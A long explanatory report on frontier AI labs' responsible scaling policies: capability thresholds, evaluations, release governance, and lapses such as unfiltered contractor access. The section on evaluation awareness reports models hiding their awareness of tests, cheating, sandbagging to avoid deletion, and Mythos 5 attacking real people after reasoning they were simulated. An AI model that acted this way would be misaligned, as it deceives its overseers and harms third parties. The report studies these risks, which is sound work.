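# Responsible Scaling Policies at Frontier AI Labs: Control of One Company's Releases and Response to Wider Crises

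## What a responsible scaling policy is, and what it is said to lack

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI company states in advance which dangerous abilities in its models will require which protections. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, write these policies to address extreme dangers. In the first such policy, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company dealt with misinformation, bias and privacy elsewhere.

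Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, and it is the oldest of its kind. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and other companies use other titles. "Scaling policy" is a convenient name for all of these documents.

### One commitment from start to finish

A company that starts training a new model does not know exactly what the model will be able to do. When Anthropic wrote its RSP in September 2023, large language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced the RSP's third version. No fixed list of precautions would have suited every model in that period. The strictest precautions would require even a chess program to be secured like a weapons laboratory, while the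 mildest would be inadequate for the first model that can really help someone build a weapon. The company therefore makes a conditional promise, which Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, specified protections must be in place before anyone can use it.

Biological weapons are the usual example. Someone with an undergraduate science degree might want to produce and spread a pathogen but lack the practical knowledge, and a model that could supply it would remove one of the main obstacles. The company therefore defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will strengthen its protections. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets this threshold at systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and use them.

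The company then tests the model, often with outside biologists, to see how much more help it gives than was already available. In 2023 Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as the baseline, so a model that only repeats what is in a library does not cross the threshold. It deliberately left rival companies' models out of the baseline, because even if every other company's models were dangerous, that would not excuse its own.

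A result that puts the model over the threshold is a trigger, an observation that obliges the company to take the action it wrote down. Here the action is to put two sets of safeguards in place, because the danger can reach the public by two routes.

One route is to ask the model for help with a weapon, perhaps disguising the request to get past the model's training (known as jailbreaking). To counter this, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions, and the company offers bounties to outsiders who find a way around the classifiers. The other route is to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the classifiers. The 2023 policy required security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would probably fail to steal the weights, and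 that even a state could not do it cheaply.

A company may release the model only when both sets of safeguards are working, a decision point called a deployment gate. Anthropic's first policy also covered internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company that built it, because a compromised employee could misuse the model there or the model could escape while in use. For the same reason, the company promised to have its security measures ready before it trained such a model.

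Anthropic switched on these safeguards in May 2025. It had more success implementing them than determining whether its models were dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic reports that its classifiers grew steadily more accurate and that the safeguards as a whole came at a reasonable cost. But on biological weapons, it could not show either that the risk from its models was low or that it was high, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

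Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems like the chess program and required no safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at this level might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not, but too unreliably to be of much use. The filters and weight security in the example belong to ASL-3. The biosafety analogy fails at the highest level, because laboratories know which viruses belong there, whereas ASL-4 would apply to systems nobody had yet built. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and conceded that this amounted to "building the airplane while flying it".

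### From one company to twelve

Anthropic credited the general framework for its policy to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and to ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and was later renamed METR. The policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Within weeks the British government published guidance on "responsible capability scaling", ahead of the AI summit it hosted that November. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year, and Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

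At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to test their models for severe risks and to publish a framework for managing them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. A later edition of *Common Elements* counts twelve companies with published policies, and METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

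Six signatories had published no framework when METR drew up the index: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. Some of the six may have published frameworks since. Three of the six are Chinese, and no Chinese company is among the twelve, which matters if these policies are to work together as a system.

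The documents keep changing. The ninth version of Anthropic's RSP, numbered 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its own framework, meaning that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

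California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now all push frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the means to check. Anthropic meets these duties in a separate compliance document and still describes its RSP as voluntary. The law may now require a developer to publish a framework, but the developer still largely chooses what to promise in it.

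### Strong at the gate, weak beyond it

These policies are almost entirely about preventing harm. In a 2026 conference paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha argues that this focus makes them "strong at local gating" but "weak at global adaptability". Without certain additions, he writes, the policies risk "either paralysis or ad hoc responses once crises unfold".

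Local gating is control of deployment decisions within a single organisation. The bioweapons example is local because one company runs the tests, builds the filters and decides on the release. Mengesha defines global adaptability less precisely. Judging by the rest of his paper, it is the ability of companies, governments and infrastructure operators to change course together when events don't go as planned. "Global" here means system-wide, so either a national or a worldwide crisis could expose a lack of it.

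The two bad outcomes could follow even if the gate in the example worked. The company might release its model with every safeguard in place, and a thief might still copy the weights and, some months later, be running the copy on rented servers abroad. The company could tighten its filters, but that would not affect the copy. The cloud provider could shut the servers down if it knew what to look for, and health agencies could watch for an outbreak if somebody told them what the copy can do. Paralysis would mean that they all argue about whether the danger is real while the copy keeps running. An ad hoc response would mean that each does the first thing that occurs to it, which might work, but nobody could have checked beforehand whether their actions would work together.

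Mengesha finds three things missing from responsible scaling policies. Cross-domain triggers would call for action when harm spreads from one area to another, as when a cyberattack undermines biosafety in a laboratory. A crisis that spreads this way, or that fits no single category of a policy, is called a cross-hazard crisis. External signposts are warning signs outside the company, found in damage to society rather than in a model's test scores. Pre-committed adaptation pathways are courses of action that the parties agree on before they need them, and he proposes a public registry for them. He expects prevention to work most of the time, but argues that measures with 99 per cent reliability still leave failures for somebody to deal with.

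Mengesha's paper compares the policies with older arrangements in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, but it does not test its argument by following a company through a crisis. Some outside evidence supports his argument. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, compared Anthropic's first RSP with the British guidance. They praised its commitment to pause and urged other companies to copy it, but they found almost nothing in it about telling governments of a danger. The one exception applied late, when a bad actor was scaling up so fast that global catastrophe was imminent.

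Anthropic's own assessment in February 2026 was split in a similar way. Anthropic judged that the RSP had worked inside the company by giving staff a reason to build stronger safeguards. It had also hoped that each threshold would prompt other developers and governments to act together, but that mostly did not happen. This only partly supports Mengesha, because Anthropic was hoping for more prevention in more places, while he is asking who does what after prevention has failed. His question would still need an answer if every developer had ASL-3 safeguards.

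Mengesha considers these policies the natural place to base a wider crisis plan, because the companies build and run the models and already write the documents. One could object that a release rule is the wrong place to look for a crisis plan, but his argument is reasonable as a starting point. It does not show that company policies would be enough by themselves, and he does not think they would be. He also wants cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file plans.

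Mengesha credits the policies with "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment absent required safeguards". A firm commitment is a promise to act in a stated way once a trigger occurs, without weighing the pros and cons again. Anthropic's RSP did contain one. In the 2023 version, which Mengesha cites, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still ruled out training or deploying catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the company withdrew the unconditional promise in February 2026.

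Scaling policies therefore need to be judged on three separate questions, each requiring different evidence. The first is whether a policy still restrains a company when its executives face an actual release and ambiguous test results. The second is whether it helps anyone once harm spreads from one hazard to another, or from one company to others. The third is how binding the commitments should be, which affects both release decisions and the response to wider harm. A company can commit to limits on absolute risk, the danger its models pose after safeguards regardless of what other companies do, or on marginal risk, the danger its models add to what others' models already pose. A firm commitment on absolute risk gives outsiders something to plan around, but it can also oblige a careful company to stop while less careful competitors continue. Anthropic cited that possibility as its reason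 for dropping its own commitment.

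## Setting capability thresholds and testing for them

Companies set capability thresholds by starting from a harm and working back to the model. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), analysts look for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then define the threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to go down one of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the path to a biological weapon into five stages: having the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. OpenAI tests whether a model can help at each stage, for instance by troubleshooting laboratory work, and whether it can operate tools itself, for instance to order ingredients online.

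OpenAI sets a capability threshold only for a risk that meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion did not meet these conditions, and now handles it under other rules. It listed nuclear weapons as a subject for further research, partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Google has thresholds that cover both, though it calls the one for manipulation exploratory.

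The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a framework built this way applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. Requiring measurability is awkward because a danger can drop off the list when nobody knows how to test for it, even though it may not be small. OpenAI's research list partly addresses this by including long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI warns that a model with this ability and strong hacking skills might get past the company's monitoring, and so weaken its control of every other risk. OpenAI therefore considers how risks in different categories interact, at least within the company, but it has no threshold for harm that begins as a cyberattack and ends in a hospital or a laboratory.

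Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could reach a dangerous model through a series of small steps without ever recording a large increase.

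### One hazard, three wordings

Anthropic's current thresholds date from July 2026, Google's from April 2026, and OpenAI's from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation in May, when it published a separate document on legal requirements. By September, a revision of the framework was under way.

| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
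| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help for novices, compared with 2021 tools | Critical: help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Novel weapons | A substitute for a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | No separate threshold |
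| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the RSP | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so with unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| A model that acts against its developers' intentions | Heavy reliance, wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | No threshold, only research categories | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |

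All three companies also have a threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons concern models that help almost the same kind of person, but their higher thresholds differ. Anthropic's concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The model would replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI's would cover a model that gave any expert comparable help. Google's wording covers only attackers with low to medium resources, so a model that was useful only to a rich team might cross a threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google.

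A company also has to guess a lot to estimate what Google calls "expected harm". Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups a year try to make a pathogen, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a success kills 100,000 people. Expected deaths are then 100 a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 1 in 1,000, expected deaths rise to 1,000, an increase of 900. Tests of the model help estimate only the change in the chance of success. The company has to get the number of groups and the deaths per success from other sources, and the expected harm is proportional to each. Anthropic's "significantly help" and OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance implicitly depend on the same estimates.

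The gap on cyberattacks in Anthropic's column is surprising, given that OpenAI placed Astra at its highest cyber level in September. Anthropic does restrict hacking with its models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. No threshold in the RSP's table governs the choice of cybersecurity safeguards.

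Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of critical levels so that its strictest rules would apply to the worst threats. In April 2026, it added a lower tier, called "Tracked" levels, for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, differs because it depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model could cross it by getting broad access to a company's internal systems, without becoming any more capable.

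### From test results to a decision

Most testing starts with automated tasks, because companies release models too often to assemble experts every time. OpenAI decides in advance what score on such a test suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", which might involve specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model or a study in a working laboratory. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for hardly describing the tests, so that readers have to look for them in system cards, the reports that companies publish on new models.

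Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes one of the more elaborate tests. Participants used the model to write reports on two scenarios, one about rare earths and one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

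A capability test measures what the testers managed to get out of a model, and an attacker may get more. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI tests its models at their most powerful settings, in a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If it intended to release the weights, it would also try retraining the model on dangerous material, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better elicitation techniques. Google relaxes this standard for AI research capabilities, on the reasonable assumption that nobody will try harder than Google to speed up that research with its own models.

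Companies also want a margin that gives them warning before a model reaches the threshold. Google sets an "alert threshold" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If models improve faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the alert. It may also reset the alert after a model reaches it, provided that the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable. Since the framework does not specify the size of the margin, outsiders cannot tell whether Google has changed the alert for sound reasons or for convenience.

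At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which considers them alongside other information and makes a recommendation to top management. The process can be quick. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had tested Astra over the previous few days and had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. It did not wait for the firmer finding it reached in September. Anthropic had also erred on the side of caution in 2025, when it had doubts about biological weapons. This approach is sensible while such doubt is unusual, but as models improve, companies will be able to rule out less, and a threshold that every new model might have crossed will no longer distinguish between them.

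### Anthropic's rules, from numbers to arguments

According to the changelog in Anthropic's current RSP, the company's first policy, from 2023, called for using 1 per cent of compute on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed its tests and the dangerous level. Anthropic specified its tests in advance and reassessed models after every three months of post-training improvements.

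Version 2, in October 2024, dropped the 1 per cent and the sixfold buffer. It required a full assessment at each fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both makes a ninefold rise. The old buffer was large enough to cover a fourfold interval, if both are counted in effective compute. A model that had only just passed one assessment would be two-thirds of the way to the dangerous level by the next (four divided by six). Without a fixed buffer, outsiders could not do this calculation under version 2. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, with informal estimates of what further scaling might add.

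Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of well, that tests chosen beforehand could miss a new danger or raise an alarm too soon, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons to let researchers replace a test. Anthropic's reason for removing the sixfold buffer is weaker. It said the science was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed, but that uncertainty could also be a reason to choose a wider one.

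In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in well-defined groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, stopped tying thresholds to fixed tests or lists of protections. In the current text Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and accepts that companies may differ greatly on what counts as one.

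Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and giving its reasons for continuing. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It has also removed the figures it used to define catastrophe in 2023. Version 3.4 relies on the plain meaning of the term and mentions existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

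Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what replaced the numbers. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight main claims, some with several subclaims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. Readers can identify weak steps in the argument, which they couldn't do if the report only stated that a model had passed.

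Under the first version of the policy, an auditor with access to Anthropic's records could have given a yes-or-no answer on whether the company had spent the 1 per cent and kept the sixfold buffer. An auditor now has to judge whether an argument is strong enough, and Anthropic's executives can honestly disagree with that judgement. Mowshowitz describes the practice as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he thinks it usually leads to good decisions. He may well be right, but when the tests do not settle the matter, outsiders are relying on the judgement of the people whose release is at stake.

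### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test is saturated, and no longer useful, when models score close to its maximum. Since 13 or 14 of 16 participants already said they could not have finished without Mythos 5.2, even a far stronger model could barely raise that count. The feasibility score still has room to rise, so it is the better measure for tracking further gains.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Teams in the same exercise reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. A patient attacker could work around such problems, but some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release and were also under pressure from computing costs (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

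Test scores are also imperfect evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Participants in the Mythos exercise submitted reports, and graders judged whether the plans looked workable. Anthropic found that the model cited research with only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work, which suggests that an impressive report could contain a poor plan. Graders could also mark down a plan that a skilled technician could make work. Laboratory studies would provide better evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the question for the most dangerous agents.

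### Models that suspect a test

These problems would exist even if models behaved the same in tests as in real use, but models can increasingly tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. In December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

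Other figures are lower because they count different things. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the share at 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Counting only the awareness a model discloses gives the lowest figures. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor recognised slightly fewer evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions. A tester who reads only models' written reasoning will therefore miss most of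 their awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a Mythos model that acted on its awareness without leaving any trace in that reasoning.

Two results imply that tests make models look safer than they are, because models can behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, in which Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time when tempted. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) had reported a similar pattern from work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a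 model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks a test is about finishing the job at any cost might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

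A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also become an excuse for bad behaviour. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one made through software the victims depend on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper advises testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model says it thinks none of it is real.

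These studies suggest that no fixed correction can account for a model's awareness of being tested, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and its interpretation of what is being tested. If awareness always made a model look better than it is, a company could allow for it with a wider margin.

Some thresholds are more exposed to this problem than others. A model only has to behave well during an alignment test to mislead it, but to mislead a biology test it has to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is stranger behavior, but IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. OpenAI plans to use elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems has no such fallback,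 because it depends partly on what the model is inclined to do. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety at this threshold because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should design tests on the assumption that a model understands its situation and reasons strategically, and that game theory can help. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings so they can detect awareness that a model does not put into words, and alter it to see what happens. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes combining fixed tests with simulated deployments, adversarial audits and monitoring of models in training and use. It has also begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. That comparison requires records of real use. A company can collect these from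 its own staff before a public release, but only after deciding to let them use the model.

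## Deciding whether a model may be released

An AI company makes at least two decisions about a new model. It first decides whether its own staff may use the model, and weeks or months later it decides whether the public may. The public release gets the longer review.

### Who writes, who signs and who can object

At Anthropic, staff specialists assess the dangers and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. Everything then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. Because a launch can fall between two Risk Reports, the RSO also approves individual decisions to develop or deploy a model.

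The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve a Risk Report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This extra approval makes sense because a company that wants to launch can usually point to a rival with worse safeguards. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role, so the question probably goes to the chief executive and the RSO first.

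Any staff member can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. A director can receive complaints about the RSO. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. All staff with regular clearance saw it until July 2026, but they now get a lightly redacted version. Neither these employees nor outside reviewers can stop a launch by objecting. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR could only comment.

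Disagreements seem to reach senior staff. Claude had access to internal messages and documents for its review of the August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude found that the decision to raise one of the risk ratings "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more power than OpenAI's advisory group,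 because Anthropic needs the RSO's approval, while OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group. But the RSO is an employee and would have to stand up to the chief executive to use that power.

All of these arrangements need people to do the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. The advisory group and the committee named in the framework would not have to change if the team beneath them shrank.

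Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left the decision to whichever of Google's corporate governance bodies was appropriate. That body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) This arrangement may work as well inside Google as Anthropic's does, but outsiders who want a bad decision explained would first have to find out which body made it, while at Anthropic they can find out who holds the two posts and ask them.

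### The first launches with stricter safeguards

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. It did so because version 2 of its policy required it to show that a model was safe enough to release without them, and it could no longer show this. If the policy had instead required proof of danger, Anthropic could have launched with its old safeguards and truthfully reported that its tests were inconclusive.

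Anthropic added the misuse filters and weight protections described earlier when it launched the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report's cybersecurity content, lists ten security controls now in use. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's network, which gives the company more time to notice a thief copying the weights. Another requires two people to approve access to the weights.

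Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the company had to guard against, whereas the earlier one had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. That is plausible, but an if-then commitment is meant to fix the conditions before anyone knows how burdensome they will be, and editing a requirement the week before it first applies partly undermines that purpose.

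OpenAI reached the same point two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice meaningful help with severe biological harm. It added a fast classifier to identify conversations about biology and a second model to examine them more closely. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI used its judgement in treating these models as High, but its framework then required safeguards before release.

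Neither company announced a delay. The visible effect in both cases was additional protection that had to be ready by launch day. Requiring this may be the most useful thing a deployment gate does. Anthropic calls its RSP a "forcing function", and although it is not an impartial judge of its own policy, the description fits how companies work. Safety research without a deadline competes with other work for time, but when a launch depends on it, the sales staff and product managers also want it finished.

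### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic's most restrictive release decision had much less to do with its written policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and reported a "striking leap" in its scores on many tests. The company had found a large improvement in the model's ability to attack computer systems. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers could use them.

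The RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no rule in it called for this restriction. Anthropic made a separate judgement that was more cautious than its policy. That is more reassuring about the people who made the decision than about the policy, because outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the text and cannot count on a similar one next time. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls it odd that the company's core threat models still leave out cyber risks. He understands the argument that an attack on computers alone would not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks the company has to deal with such attacks in practice.

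General release followed in June, once Anthropic had safeguards it considered adequate. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) says it chose to offer the new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of the model's capabilities. Fable, the public configuration, has filters that block a wider range of requests. Mythos remained available by invitation. An earlier copy of the card describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

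The public and invited versions have identical weights, so they differ only while Anthropic runs the model. Anthropic still protects the weights at ASL-3, which does not cover the most capable state attackers, and it says no frontier developer can currently stop them. Mowshowitz thinks this protection is not good enough for models at this level. He has a strong case, because the difference between the two versions would disappear if the weights were stolen.

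Anthropic also kept adjusting the filters after launch. Fable's biology filter initially blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains how the company consulted internal and outside experts, rewrote the definitions of allowed and forbidden content, and retrained the filter to block far fewer of these requests. It checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. The RSP commits Anthropic to filters at least as robust as the first ones it used. Above that minimum, the company can change what the public may ask without making another release decision.

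Anthropic also failed to restrict Mythos Preview, a model too dangerous for general release, to the users it had invited. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model directly. The key gave access to the model for about two weeks, without the filters that block biological weapons content. Anthropic found out only because an outsider tipped it off in April 2026, and it cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the weights or reached customers' data.

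### Eleven months without filters

A larger failure involved the same kind of platform, where AI companies pay contractors to converse with models, rate the answers and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with ASL-3 filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. They exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models.

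The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which stopped the filters from blocking answers and turned off the record of what they would have blocked. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed lighter protection for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, provided that access controls and monitoring replaced the strictest filters, but neither was in place for the contractors. Outside firms vetted them, and many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the filters were meant to stop. In a footnote to its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses.

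Routine checks of the filter logs could not have revealed the problem, because the logs were missing too. Neither The Next Web nor the cybersecurity commentary explains what first alerted Anthropic. The company had to use stored conversations to find out what had happened. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 on the same systems. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

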